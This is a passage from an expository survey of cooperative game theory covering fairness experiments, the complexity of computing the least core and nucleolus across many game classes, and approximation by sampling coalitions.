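| Average, baskets earned in a quiz | 17.70 | 11.42 | 10.88 |
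| Average, baskets assigned at random | 18.33 | 11.15 | 10.53 |
| Average, musicians | 21.69 | 8.93 | 9.38 |

The deciders gave more to the recipient whom the others could not replace, but far from everything. Across the games, the average allocations were close to a mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both experiments with baskets and 0.61 for the musicians. Whether the recipients had earned their baskets made almost no difference, though the deciders did not know how hard the quiz was.

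These figures could also reflect some support for the core. In four of the games, including this one, the Shapley value is halfway between an equal split and the only core allocation, so a weight of 0.37 on the Shapley value gives the same division as a weight of about 0.18 on the core allocation. Raising the total from $40 to $70 helps to distinguish the two explanations. In the quiz experiment, the average payment to the recipient in A's position was about a third of the way from an equal split to the Shapley value in both games. It was 16 per cent of the way to the nucleolus when the total was $40 and 26 per cent when it was $70. A fixed mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value therefore fits better. But every game in these experiments had a non-empty core, so the results provide little evidence of how people would choose between unavoidable shortfalls.

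In all of these games, a player working alone could make nothing. d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, let single players make something in two online experiments, in which 75 and 74 participants divided 60 gold pieces among three characters playing a video game. In one game, A makes 20 alone, and B and C make 5 each. A and B together make 60, A and C make 30, B and C make 45, and all three make 60. The Shapley value is (25, 25, 10). The least core is (20, 35, 5), which favours B because B is much more useful to C than A is. Most participants chose something between an equal split and giving everything to A, the player who could make the most alone.

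The participants also violated two of Shapley's axioms. They gave a null player nothing in only 11 per cent of divisions, and they often changed their division when additivity required it to stay the same. They mostly respected symmetry. In the two comparisons that tested coalitional monotonicity, 97 per cent and 77 per cent of participants satisfied it. At least a third of the participants in the first experiment split the gold equally in each game, and the setting may have encouraged this. One participant remarked that players of such games usually share their loot evenly.

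The core does better in some studies in which people bargain for themselves, but the results are mixed. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources* describes three experimental games about sharing the cost of water projects, all of which ended with an allocation in the core, although earlier games had not. In *Coalition Formation in a Five-Person Market Game*, 11 groups of five students each played six games, and none of the four solution concepts tested fully explained the outcomes. According to d'Eon and Larson, players in strong positions rarely took full advantage of them in one of the first experiments on cooperative games, published by Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering in 1954.

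The clearest support for the core comes from market data, not laboratory experiments. *An empirical test of cooperative game solution concepts* (Williams, 1988) used data from real markets and was the largest test of its kind at the time. Its results supported the core, and especially a solution in which the ratio of what the others would lose if a player left to what that player would lose is the same for every player. Support for the Shapley value and the nucleolus was weaker. Yan and Procaccia cite this study as evidence that people see the core as fair. But market data show what people were able to get, which may not be what they considered fair. The owner of the only left glove can end up with all 40 even if everyone, including that owner, thinks the owners of the right gloves deserve a share.

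## Why the least core is hard to compute

The linear program for the least core has 2ⁿ − 2 constraints, one for every proper coalition. With 20 players there are about a million constraints, which an ordinary computer can handle, but with 100 players there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that wrote down a billion constraints every second would take about 40 trillion years to list them.

An analyst faces three obstacles: finding the value of each coalition, writing down the program, and solving it. The first alone can take too long. If the players are delivery firms, v(S) depends on the best routes for serving the customers of S, and those routes are hard to find. At one second per coalition, 20 players would take 12 days and 30 players would take 34 years. Delbianco and Tohmé calculated the values of all 32,768 coalitions for a forecasting model with 15 input variables. In *A Linear Programming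 Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025) propose a faster way to approximate the core, but they don't count the work of determining v, which they note can also be a complex problem.

If the values of all coalitions are given, the linear program can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) pointed out in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* that this makes the question nearly trivial, because the input is itself exponentially long in the number of players, so even an algorithm that reads every value counts as fast. They turned instead to games with a short description from which anyone can quickly calculate v(S) for any one coalition S. A parliament with 100 parties, for example, can be described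 by 100 seat counts and a quota. The linear program for such a game is still far too long to write down.

### Solving a program without listing its constraints

Suppose someone proposes an equal split of 120 among the three firms and claims that no pair is more than 10 short. A and B are 20 short, which is enough to reject the claim without checking the other five constraints. Checking such a claim is called the separation problem: given an allocation x and a number ε, find a coalition S whose shortfall, v(S) − x(S), exceeds ε, or show that none exists. Finding the coalition with the largest shortfall solves this problem.

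The ellipsoid method, which Leonid Khachiyan applied to linear programming in 1979, needs only a way to find a coalition whose shortfall exceeds ε at a given allocation, or to confirm that there is none. The algorithm starts with a ball large enough to contain the whole ε-core and tests the allocation at its centre. If some coalition S has a shortfall above ε there, every allocation in the ε-core must give S more than the centre does. The algorithm therefore discards the half of the ball in which S gets less, encloses the other half in an ellipsoid of smaller volume, and tests the new centre. The volume shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so before long either a centre passes the test or the remaining region is too small to contain an ε-core, which means that ε is too low. Repeating the search with higher or lower values of ε narrows the range that contains ε*.

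Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1981) proved in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization* that, for a class of bounded convex sets, a polynomial-time algorithm for the separation problem exists if and only if one exists for maximising every linear objective over those sets. The least core can therefore be computed efficiently despite its many constraints, as long as there is a quick way to find the coalition whose share falls furthest short of its value. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* uses the same equivalence in each round of its algorithm for the nucleolus.

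*The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2015) studies a game in which this works. Each player owns one link of a network, and a coalition earns 1 if its links contain a route from a source to a destination. If the network has 50 stages with two parallel links at each, there are 100 players and about 10¹⁵ routes. But the most underpaid winning coalition consists of the owners of the route with the lowest total payment. Any standard shortest-path algorithm can find that route by treating the payment to each link's owner as the link's length.

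When the separation problem is hard, the theorem implies only that some linear objective over the ε-core is hard to optimise, such as the total payoff to a particular group of players. But computing the least core involves just one objective, and a particular game may allow a faster way to optimise it. Proving that ε* or a least-core allocation is hard to find therefore takes a separate argument for each kind of game.

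The ellipsoid method is mainly useful for proving that a problem can be solved in polynomial time. Tanaka and Matsui (2021), in *Pseudo Polynomial Size LP Formulation for Calculating the Least Core Value*, note that it cannot match the older simplex method in practice. Practitioners more often start with a few constraints and add others when they find them violated.

### Weighted voting games

In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, such as a number of seats, and a coalition has value 1 if its total weight reaches a quota q and 0 otherwise. With three players who have one vote each and a quota of two, any pair can win. Each player belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' payoffs add up to 2 and some pair gets at most ⅔. An equal split gives every pair exactly ⅔, which is ⅓ less than the pair's value, so ε* is ⅓.

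If no payment is negative, only winning coalitions can receive less than their value, so the most underpaid coalition is the winning one that receives the least. Finding it means choosing which players to leave out. They should hold as much of the money as possible, but their combined weight can be at most W − q, where W is the total weight, because otherwise the remaining players would lose. This is the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. It is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for many other problems that have resisted decades of effort, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

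Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, in *On the Computational Complexity of Weighted Voting Games*, proved that ε* and least-core allocations are also hard to find. They started from Partition, another NP-hard problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same sum K. They turned each number into a player with that weight, added one more player with weight K, and set the quota at K.

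The list 4, 2, 2 splits evenly, with K = 4. The game then has three winning coalitions that share no members: the player with weight 4 from the list, the two players with weight 2, and the extra player. At least one of these coalitions gets at most ⅓ of the prize, so ε* is ⅔, and the extra player gets exactly ⅓. The list 3, 3, 2 has the same total but doesn't split evenly. Any two players from the list now win, with 5 or 6 votes, and so does the extra player alone. Giving the extra player ⅖ and the others ⅕ each leaves every winning coalition with at least ⅖, which lowers ε* to ⅗.

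The same is true of longer lists. If an even split exists, ε* is exactly ⅔. If not, every winning coalition without the extra player has at least K + 1 votes, one more than it needs. An allocation can then give the extra player more, and ε* is at most ⅔ − 1/(6K). An algorithm that calculated ε* would therefore solve Partition. So would one that found any least-core allocation, because the extra player gets ⅓ if an even split exists and more if it doesn't.

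A quota of one third of the votes is unusual because it lets opposing groups win at the same time, but Elkind and colleagues also have a construction that uses simple majority rule. The extra player has a single vote, and the quota is K + 1 out of 2K + 1. With the list 3, 3, 2, the extra vote never changes the result. Any two of the other three players can win, and the only least-core allocation is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). With 4, 2, 2, the extra vote can break a tie, and the only least-core allocation is (⅖, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕). Elkind and colleagues used this construction to prove that it is hard to tell whether a given player gets anything under the nucleolus. In these games, the extra player gets something exactly when the others can tie, and deciding whether they can tie is the Partition problem again.

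It is much easier to tell whether the core is empty, because that depends only on whether some player has a veto. Player i has a veto if the others have fewer than q votes between them, so checking takes one subtraction per player.

The other tasks are hard only when the weights are large. When they are modest, an algorithm can fill in a table instead of searching through every coalition. It adds the players one at a time and records, for each total weight up to W, the smallest amount received by any group of that weight formed from the players added so far. Each new player either joins such a group or stays out, so each entry is the smaller of two numbers. After the last player, the smallest entry at a weight of q or more belongs to the most underpaid winning coalition. The table has about nW entries. For the US Electoral College, with 51 players and 538 votes, this means about 27,000 entries,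 compared with more than 2 × 10¹⁵ coalitions.

Elkind and colleagues combined this table with the ellipsoid method. Tanaka and Matsui instead built the table into a linear program that ordinary software can solve. Solving it for the Electoral College, with an older distribution of votes among the states, took 1.3 seconds and gave an ε* of about 0.498. The resulting allocation gives each state a share of the prize in proportion to its votes, so a bare majority of 270 votes receives 270/538 of the prize, or about 0.502.

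Algorithms of this kind are called pseudo-polynomial because their running time is polynomial in the values of the weights but not in the number of digits needed to write them. In Tanaka and Matsui's random games with 120 players, the average time rose from 20 to 281 seconds when the largest possible weight rose from 40 to 120. A company with 100 shareholders and a billion shares would need a table with 100 billion entries.

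For large weights, Elkind and colleagues approximate ε* by rounding the payments instead of the weights. The table then records, for each total payment, the largest weight a coalition could have. When the core is empty, the method gives a number between ε* and (1 + δ)ε* for any chosen δ > 0, in time polynomial in the length of the input and in 1/δ. A small relative error is possible because ε* is then at least 1/n. Some player gets at least 1/n of the prize, and since nobody has a veto, some coalition can win without that player and receives at most 1 − 1/n. The approximation does not make Partition easy, because the proof guarantees a gap of only 1/(6K) between the two cases, and running the method with a δ small enough to detect that gap could take exponential time when K has many digits.

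### Games on graphs

In the games that Deng and Papadimitriou studied, the players are points in a graph, such as cities, and some pairs are joined by a weighted link, such as a road whose weight is the income it brings in. A coalition's value is the total weight of the links among its members. Because players affect each other only in pairs, the Shapley value is always in the least core. The Shapley value gives each player half the weight of each of its links, so a least-core allocation can be found by addition alone.

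Finding ε* can be much harder. A cut divides the players into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the links between them. At the Shapley value, the shortfall of S is minus half the weight of the cut that separates S from everyone else, so ε* is minus half the weight of the lightest cut. If no weight is negative, network-flow algorithms find the lightest cut quickly. But links that lose money have negative weights. If every link has weight −1, the lightest cut is the one that crosses the most links, and finding it is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

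When a graph has both positive and negative weights, even the sign of ε* is hard to determine. To prove this, Deng and Papadimitriou started with n points whose links have non-negative weights that add up to C, and asked whether some cut weighs more than K. They reversed the sign of every weight, added two new points, and linked each new point to every old point with weight C. They gave the link between the two new points the weight K − nC.

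A cut that keeps the new points together crosses at least two links of weight C, which outweigh all the negative links among the old points. A cut that separates the new points crosses exactly n links of weight C, one for each old point. Its total weight is therefore nC + (K − nC) minus the weight of the corresponding cut in the original graph, or K minus that weight. So the new game has an empty core exactly when the original graph has a cut heavier than K. The players in such a game can easily agree on the Shapley value, which minimizes the largest shortfall, but they can't tell whether any group still has a reason to leave.

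### Costs that rise with congestion

When players share a cost, v(S) is what coalition S would pay on its own, and x(S) − v(S) is the amount it overpays. Costs are supermodular if adding a player to a larger group raises the cost by at least as much as adding that player to a smaller group inside it. Congestion often has this effect. When costs are supermodular, the core is empty unless the cost of every group is the sum of its members' separate costs.

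Schulz and Uhan (2007), in *Encouraging Cooperation in Sharing Supermodular Costs*, showed that for any graph, there is such a game whose least-core value equals the graph's maximum cut. They set a coalition's cost at twice the number of links among its members and charged each player 1 per link. Coalition S then overpays by the number of links between S and everyone else. No other allocation has a lower maximum overpayment. Under any allocation, the overpayments of S and of everyone else add up to twice the number of links between them, so one of the two sides must overpay by at least half that total. This is a graph game with a weight of −2 on every link.

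In general, ε* is hard even to approximate closely. In *Sharing Supermodular Costs* (2010), Schulz and Uhan proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than 17/16 unless P = NP. In 2013, they gave an algorithm that guarantees a factor of 3. It runs the ellipsoid method with a procedure that finds a coalition whose overpayment is at least a third of the largest.

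A reasonably good allocation is easier to find than a good estimate of ε*. If the players join in any order and each pays the cost they add, no coalition pays less than it would alone, because costs are supermodular. The overpayment of a coalition S is therefore at most the combined overpayment of S and everyone else, which is v(N) − v(S) − v(N \ S). This total is the same for every allocation, and one of the two sides must bear at least half of it, so ε* is at least half the total. Hence no coalition overpays by more than 2ε* under this allocation, which can be found without calculating ε*.

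### Scheduling

A scheduling game has supermodular costs. Each player has a job for a shared machine, with a processing time p_i and a cost w_i for every hour until the job is done. The cost of a coalition is the lowest total its members could achieve with a machine of their own, which they reach by running their jobs in decreasing order of w_i/p_i.

Schulz and Uhan gave a formula for a least-core allocation of this game, which one can write as

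x_i = w_i p_i + ½ Σ p_j w_i (over jobs j before i) + ½ Σ p_i w_j (over jobs j after i).

Each player pays for their own job and for half the cost of every delay that they cause or suffer. This works because any two jobs run in the same order in every coalition. The total cost is therefore the sum of the w_i p_i plus one delay cost for each pair, so players again affect each other only in pairs. This formula gives the Shapley value, which must be in the least core.

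The least-core value is half the largest saving that anyone could make by dividing the jobs between two machines:

ε* = ½ max over S of [v(N) − v(S) − v(N without S)].

Finding the best division of jobs between two machines is NP-hard. The link to Partition is clearest when each job's hourly cost equals its length in hours. The delay cost for two jobs is then the product of their lengths, and the saving from a second machine is the total length of the jobs on one machine times the total on the other. This product is largest when the totals are as equal as possible. Jobs of 4, 2 and 2 hours can split into 4 and 4, so ε* is ½ × 4 × 4 = 8. Jobs of 3, 3 and 2 hours split into 5 and 3 at best, so ε* is ½ × 5 × 3 = 7.5. The formula gives payments of (24, 10, 10) for the first set of jobs and (16.5, 16.5, 10) for the second, and it doesn't require finding the best split.

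Players who only want to divide the bill therefore have an easy task. An authority that wants to set the smallest charge on opening a second machine needs ε* itself, which is hard to compute exactly. Schulz and Uhan showed that ε* can be approximated to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, though greater accuracy requires more computation.

### Which tasks are hard

In the table, "easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for all the NP-hard problems above.

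| Game | Is the core empty? | Is a given allocation in the ε-core? | What is ε*? | Find a least-core allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting | Easy | Hard | Hard, but easy to approximate | Hard |
| Graph with positive and negative weights | Hard | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| Supermodular costs in general | Easy | Hard | Hard, even to within a factor below 17/16 | Easy if overpayments may reach 2ε* |
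| Scheduling | Easy | Hard | Hard, but easy to approximate | Easy |

Deciding whether the core is empty is never harder than computing ε*, because ε* determines whether the core is empty. Computing ε* from a least-core allocation still requires finding the most underpaid coalition under that allocation.

Finding a least-core allocation can be hard even when finding a core allocation is easy. In a minimum-cost spanning tree game, towns share the cost of the cheapest network that connects them all to a common source. A core allocation is easy to find because each town can pay for the first link on its path to the source. Yet Schulz and Uhan cite a proof by Ulrich Faigle and colleagues that finding a least-core allocation in these games is NP-hard. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) lists spanning tree games, flow games and weighted voting games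 as cases where the nucleolus is NP-hard to compute, whereas convex games allow polynomial-time algorithms.

Deng and Papadimitriou thought that such results should count against a solution concept. They saw "something obviously unfair" in a standard of fairness that takes a supercomputer to apply, and they doubted that people with limited time and computing power could base decisions on it. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the computation for the Electoral College took only 1.3 seconds. Where the search is hard for the analyst, it is also hard for a coalition, whose members have to discover that they are underpaid before they can leave because of it.

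## Games whose structure makes the least core computable

An analyst can compute the least core without listing every coalition, given a quick way to find the most underpaid one. In several kinds of game, this search is a problem that computer scientists had already solved for other purposes, such as finding the cheapest way to ship goods through a network or the best way to pair people up.

### Path games

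In a path game, a coalition earns 1 if its links contain a route from a source to a destination. Fang and colleagues give a formula for the whole least core of these games. The formula depends on the smallest cut, which is the smallest set of links whose removal would block every route.

Suppose the smallest cut has k links, where k is at least 2. If each of these links gets 1/k, every route gets at least 1/k, because every route crosses the cut. No allocation can guarantee every route more than this, because by a classical theorem the network contains k routes with no link in common, and at least one of them gets at most 1/k. So ε* is 1 − 1/k. The least core consists of the allocations that divide the prize equally among the links of a smallest cut, and all weighted averages of such allocations.

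The network with 50 stages and two parallel links at each has 50 smallest cuts, one at each stage. An allocation is in the least core if no payment is negative and the two links at each stage get the same amount. Every route then gets ½, which is ½ less than it could earn. The nucleolus pays each link 1/100.

The same calculation solves a security problem. A smuggler chooses a route, and an inspector who can watch only one link wants the best chance of catching the smuggler. Fang and colleagues note that the inspector should watch each link with a probability equal to its payment in a least-core allocation. The inspector then has at least a 1/k chance of success, whichever route the smuggler takes.

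### Flow games

In a flow game, a coalition earns the amount it can carry from the source to the destination. Suppose each link can carry one unit. If the players own all the links, the core is never empty, because paying 1 to each link in a smallest cut gives every coalition at least what it can carry. But some networks also have public links that anyone can use for free, such as public roads or shared exchange points between internet providers. In these networks, the core is non-empty only if some smallest cut contains no public link.

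For example, A and B each own a pipe from a gas field to a junction. A public pipe runs from the junction to a city, and C owns a pipe that runs directly from the field to the city. A, B and C can each deliver one unit alone. A and B together can deliver only one, because both depend on the public pipe. A and C can deliver two, as can B and C or all three together.

If A and C together may be at most ε short, they get at least 2 − ε, which leaves at most ε for B. But B alone must get at least 1 − ε, so ε is at least ½. At ε* = ½, B gets exactly ½. By the same argument A gets ½, so C gets the remaining 1.

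Tianhang Lu, Han Xiao and Qizhi Fang, in *Flow Games with Public Arcs*, show how to do this for large networks. They first prove that no payment in the least core is negative. If a coalition's best shipment leaves some members' pipes unused, dropping those members therefore cannot reduce its shortfall. So it is enough to check shipments instead of coalitions.

The largest shortfall equals the highest profit available to a trader who earns 1 for each unit delivered and pays each owner's allocated amount to use that owner's pipe. Finding it is a minimum-cost flow problem, for which fast algorithms exist. A standard method sends the first unit by the cheapest route and adds further units one at a time, rerouting earlier ones where this saves money, until another unit would cost more than it earns. With payments of (½, ½, 1), the first unit goes through A's pipe at a profit of ½, and a second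 unit through C's pipe would add nothing. With an equal split of ⅔ each, each unit earns a profit of ⅓, so A and C together are ⅔ short.

Lu, Xiao and Fang also found a short description of the whole least core. It assigns a level to every junction, from 1 at the source to 0 at the destination. The payments depend on which shipments have the largest shortfall at every least-core allocation. An owner is paid the drop in level across their link if it appears in any of these shipments, and nothing otherwise. Only public links can appear in all of these shipments, and the drops across those links add up to ε*.

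In the gas example, only the junction's level, p, is unknown. A and B each get 1 − p, and C gets the full drop of 1. The payments add up to 2, so 2(1 − p) + 1 = 2 and p = ½. The public pipe appears in every shipment with the largest shortfall, and the drop across it is also ½, which equals ε*.

This description needs roughly one constraint per link. A network with 1,000 privately owned links has about 10³⁰¹ coalitions, but a program with about a thousand constraints can describe its least core. To write that program, the analyst must first find out which links the most underpaid shipments use, which requires computing ε* and a suitable least-core allocation by the slower method of solving repeated minimum-cost flow problems. The short program is therefore mainly useful for exploring or choosing among the other allocations in the least core.

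The argument applies when the whole network can carry at least two units. If it can carry only one and the core is empty, the formula for path games, ε* = 1 − 1/k, holds with k as the size of the smallest cut that contains no public link. Without C's pipe, for example, A and B form such a cut, so each gets ½ and ε* is again ½.

Computing the nucleolus is harder because each later round has to find the most underpaid coalition among those whose payments can still vary. An ordinary minimum-cost flow computation may keep returning a coalition whose payment is already fixed, so Lu, Xiao and Fang look for the minimum-cost change to the shipment that produces a coalition whose payment is not fixed. They label the links with numbers that add up to zero for every change that stays among the fixed coalitions, and search for the minimum-cost change with a nonzero sum. They keep only the remainders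 after division by small primes so that the number of possible sums does not grow too large. They also check coalitions made up of the owners in a shipment and one owner whose link it does not use. This gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the nucleolus, whether or not the core is empty. An earlier algorithm, published by Potters, Reijnierse and Biswas in 2006, worked only when the core was non-empty.

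The method requires all links to have the same capacity. An owner's payment is a fixed fee for joining a coalition, but a minimum-cost flow charges for each unit. The two charges are the same when each link carries one unit. If a link can carry five units and its owner gets 10, the first unit costs 10 and the other four cost nothing, which the standard algorithms cannot handle. With unequal capacities, computing the nucleolus and checking whether an allocation is in the core are both NP-hard, even though a smallest cut still gives a core allocation if there are no public links.

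### Matching games

In a matching game, certain pairs of players can do business with each other, each player can have at most one partner, and a coalition's value is the most its members can earn by pairing up. The treasure expedition is a matching game because any two members can carry one piece home.

In *Matching Games*, Kern and Paulusma (2003) studied the case in which every possible pair earns 1. If the core is empty, no payment in the least core is negative, so a coalition's unpaired members cannot increase its shortfall. An analyst can therefore find the largest shortfall by giving each possible pair of players i and j the weight 1 − x_i − x_j and finding the set of separate pairs with the highest total weight. This can be done in polynomial time, so ε* and a least-core allocation are easy to compute.

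Suppose that two tennis clubs have three ordinary members each, and that A belongs to both. Members of the same club can play each other, and each match earns 1. The seven players can hold three matches at once. If any ordinary member stays at home, the others can still hold three matches, so their shortfall equals the absent member's share. Since no shortfall can exceed ε, no ordinary member can get more than ε. Two ordinary members from each club can earn 2 without the others but together get at most 4ε, so their shortfall is at least 2 − 4ε. This cannot exceed ε either, so ε is at least ⅖. At ε* = ⅖, each ordinary member gets ⅖ and A gets ⅗.

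The general description of the least core uses a standard result about pairings, the Gallai–Edmonds decomposition. It identifies a set of scarce partners, such as A. Removing them splits the remaining players into separate groups. In an even group, everyone can find a partner. In an odd group, such as the members of one club without A, any one member can be left out and the rest can all pair up. The core is empty exactly when some odd group has more than one member.

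In that case, Kern and Paulusma proved that everyone in the same odd group gets the same amount, at most ½, and that any possible pair not contained in an odd group gets at least 1. The only other constraint on the shortfall concerns the largest possible set of pairs inside the odd groups. This reduces the program for the least core to roughly one constraint per player and one per possible pair. The later programs for the nucleolus are just as short, so the nucleolus can also be computed in polynomial time.

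The least core can move money between unconnected groups. In another example adapted from Kern and Paulusma, three clubs with no members in common have 3, 3 and 5 members. They can hold 1, 1 and 2 matches, so they earn 4 in total. Under the least core, each member of the large club gets ½, so the club receives 2½ although it earns only 2. The small clubs earn 2 between them but get 1½. A given payment reduces the shortfall more when it goes to the large club, because four of its five members can play at the same time, compared with two of three in a small club. The least core leaves open how the small clubs divide their 1½, and the nucleolus gives each of their members ¼.

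If pairs earn different amounts, the same search, with each pair's value in place of 1, finds the most underpaid coalition, so a least-core allocation is still easy to find. Kern and Paulusma left computing the nucleolus of these weighted games as an open problem, which Könemann, Pashkovich and Toth solved in 2020 with a polynomial-time algorithm.

Computation becomes hard again in b-matching games, where a player can have several partners at once. A coalition pays each player once but can use that player in several pairs, so the analyst can no longer divide each payment neatly among the pairs. Flow games with unequal capacities present the same obstacle. Computing the nucleolus of a b-matching game is NP-hard, according to *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games*.

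### Convex games

The values in a convex game are supermodular, like the congestion costs described earlier. Subtracting fixed payments does not change this, so the shortfall v(S) − x(S) is also supermodular, and an algorithm can find its maximum in polynomial time. (This is usually called submodular minimisation because the standard algorithms minimise the function with its sign reversed.) To exclude the empty and grand coalitions, the analyst searches, for each pair of players i and j, for the most underpaid coalition that contains i but not j. When players share supermodular costs instead, the overpayment is submodular, and its maximum is hard to find.

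Faigle, Kern and Kuipers used this search in 2001 to compute the nucleolus of convex games in polynomial time. As Meinhardt explains, they combined the ellipsoid method with a procedure in which players settle their claims in pairs. Player i's claim against player j is the largest shortfall of any coalition that contains i but not j. If i's claim against j is larger than j's claim against i, j pays i half the difference.

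If the three firms make 210 together, for example, their game is convex and the Shapley value is (75, 70, 65). A's claim against C is the shortfall of the coalition AB, which is −45, and C's claim against A is the shortfall of BC, which is −55. C therefore pays A 5, which gives (80, 70, 60) and makes every claim equal −50. In a convex game, only the nucleolus balances every pair of claims, so this division is the nucleolus.

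In other games, the transfers can go on forever, getting ever smaller. Faigle and colleagues stop them once the result determines which part of the search region the ellipsoid method should discard. Their proof also relies on exact fractions. Meinhardt notes that with ordinary rounded arithmetic, errors can build up until the ellipsoid method fails or gives a wrong answer.

### Finding the margin in a convex game

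Giacomo Maggiorano, Alessandro Sosso and Gautier Stauffer designed an algorithm that computes ε* for convex games without the ellipsoid method. The core of a convex game is never empty, so ε* is never positive, and computing it means finding the largest margin m = −ε* by which every proper coalition's share can exceed what it could make alone.

Maggiorano and colleagues set one player aside and consider each group S of the others. S must get at least v(S) plus the margin m. It can get at most v(N) − v(N without S) − m, because the players outside S need their margin too. Splitting S into parts can make either limit stricter, since each part is a coalition with its own limits. They use a theorem by András Frank to prove that a margin m is possible exactly when no group's strictest lower limit exceeds its strictest upper limit.

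In the earlier example of three firms with a total of 210, we can find a limit on the margin m using only the shares of A and B. A can get at most 210 − 80 − m and B at most 210 − 90 − m, so together they can get at most 250 − 2m. They must also get at least 100 + m together, so the margin can be at most 50.

The algorithm starts with a margin that is far too large, finds the group whose limits conflict most, and lowers m just enough to resolve that conflict. For the firms, it takes three rounds:

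| Round | Margin tested | Largest conflict for A and B | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very large | Need 2m, can get 250 − 2m | 62.5 |
| 2 | 62.5 | Need 100 + m, can get 250 − 2m | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | None | 50 |

The letter m appears four times in the first conflict, counting 2m as two, and three times in the second. This number falls every time the algorithm lowers the margin. It is always between 2 and 2n − 2, and reaches 2n − 2 when the n − 1 remaining players are all separate on both sides. The algorithm therefore lowers the margin at most 2n − 3 times and needs one more round to confirm the answer, for at most 2n − 2 rounds in all. Each round uses submodular minimisation to find the worst group and the strictest way to split it.

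The result also proves that no larger margin is possible. The final limits for the firms come from AB, AC and BC, and a weight of ⅓ on each is an optimal solution of the dual program. Each of these coalitions' totals is therefore constant throughout the least core.

Kuipers described an earlier approach without the ellipsoid method in an unpublished manuscript, and Maggiorano and colleagues' bound on the running time is smaller than the bound for that approach by a factor of n³. With the submodular minimisation algorithm they cite, the number of coalition values to look up could still grow as fast as n¹². Ignoring constant factors, this is less than the number of coalitions, 2ⁿ, only when there are about 75 players or more. Actual running times may be much shorter because the bound describes the worst case, but it gives no reason to expect the method to be faster than listing every coalition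 in a game with 15 players.

### A dispute over the nucleolus

To find the nucleolus, Maggiorano and colleagues divide the game into smaller ones. They look for a coalition that receives the same total at every least-core allocation. This fixes the amount its members divide and the amount left for the other players, so each side can be treated as a separate game. In these smaller games, a group can also include players from the other side by giving them their share. The process repeats until each game has one player.

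Kuipers's manuscript had proposed the same approach with a shortcut in which a group hires either all the outside players or none of them. The shortcut is correct after the first division but can fail later. In Maggiorano and colleagues' counterexample, AB, BC and BCD make 3, ABC and ABD make 6, all four players make 10, and every other coalition makes nothing. ABC and D share 10 and must together get at least 6 plus two margins, so the margin is at most 2. A margin of 2 is possible, and D then gets exactly 2. By the same argument C gets 2, which leaves 6 for A and B.

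B can make nothing alone, but it can hire C for 2, make 3 and keep 1. A has no such opportunity. The nucleolus therefore gives B 1 more than A, and the allocation is (2.5, 3.5, 2, 2). The shortcut considers only hiring both C and D, which would cost B more than it brings in, so it wrongly gives A and B 3 each. Maggiorano and colleagues correct this by letting a group hire any combination of the coalitions split off earlier, and they use submodular minimisation to find the best combination.

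Meinhardt argues that the method can at best verify a nucleolus the analyst already knows. The nucleolus of a game stays the nucleolus when some players leave with their payments, but core allocations also stay in the core. An analyst who starts from the wrong least-core allocation could therefore get the wrong answer. In the same four-player game, Meinhardt starts from (2, 4, 2, 2), which is in the least core, and lets A leave with 2. The nucleolus of the remaining game gives B 4 instead of 3.5.

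But the algorithm would not separate A at this point. It separates only coalitions whose total is the same throughout the least core, and A's payment there ranges from 2 to 3. It would separate C or D, each of whom gets 2 under every least-core allocation, so it could not start from a wrong allocation. Meinhardt's example therefore does not show that the method fails.

Meinhardt's objection may stem partly from how an earlier version of the paper described the algorithm. In the description he reproduces, one step refers to the nucleolus of the current game as if it were already known. In a later version, Maggiorano and colleagues use only the total paid to the departing coalition, but they do not discuss his objection in the main text. The objection concerns only the nucleolus. Meinhardt does not dispute the calculation of ε*, which the algorithm completes before it divides the game.

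Meinhardt's practical criticism is more persuasive. Even on an estimate he considers favourable, the method for the nucleolus would become faster than an exponential-time algorithm only at about 44 players. He prefers to balance the players' claims directly by solving systems of linear equations, which takes about n³ steps per system. That figure assumes the analyst can quickly find the largest shortfall for each pair of players, which is often the difficult part. He reports using his software for games with up to 35 players, on a computer with 3 terabytes of memory.

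### Which classes are easy

"Easy" and "hard" mean the same in this table as in the earlier one. A dash marks a question that the hardness results described so far do not settle.

| Class of game | ε* | A least-core allocation | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path games | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Flow games, equal capacities, with or without public links | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Flow games, unequal capacities | – | – | Hard |
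| Matching games, one partner each | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| b-matching games | – | – | Hard |
| Convex games | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Weighted voting, modest weights | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Weighted voting, large weights | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Minimum-cost spanning tree games | – | Hard | Hard |
| Pairwise interactions, some negative | Hard | Easy | Easy |

In the last row, the nucleolus is easier to find than ε*. This is unusual because finding the nucleolus normally requires solving a sequence of programs, while finding ε* requires only the first. It happens because the nucleolus of these games is the Shapley value, provided that players may get less than they could make alone.

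## Approximating the least core in large games

Many games have no structure that makes the most underpaid coalition easy to find. For example, when a language model answers a question from 32 web pages, testing whether a subset of those pages would have been enough requires running the model on that subset alone, and there are more than four billion subsets. In such games, analysts settle for an allocation that comes close to the least core or satisfies most of its constraints. They can solve the linear program for a random sample of coalitions, adjust the payments gradually as they draw coalitions, or start with a few constraints and search for important missing ones.

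### Sampling coalitions

The simplest method is to draw some coalitions at random, find the value of each, and solve the least-core program with only those constraints.

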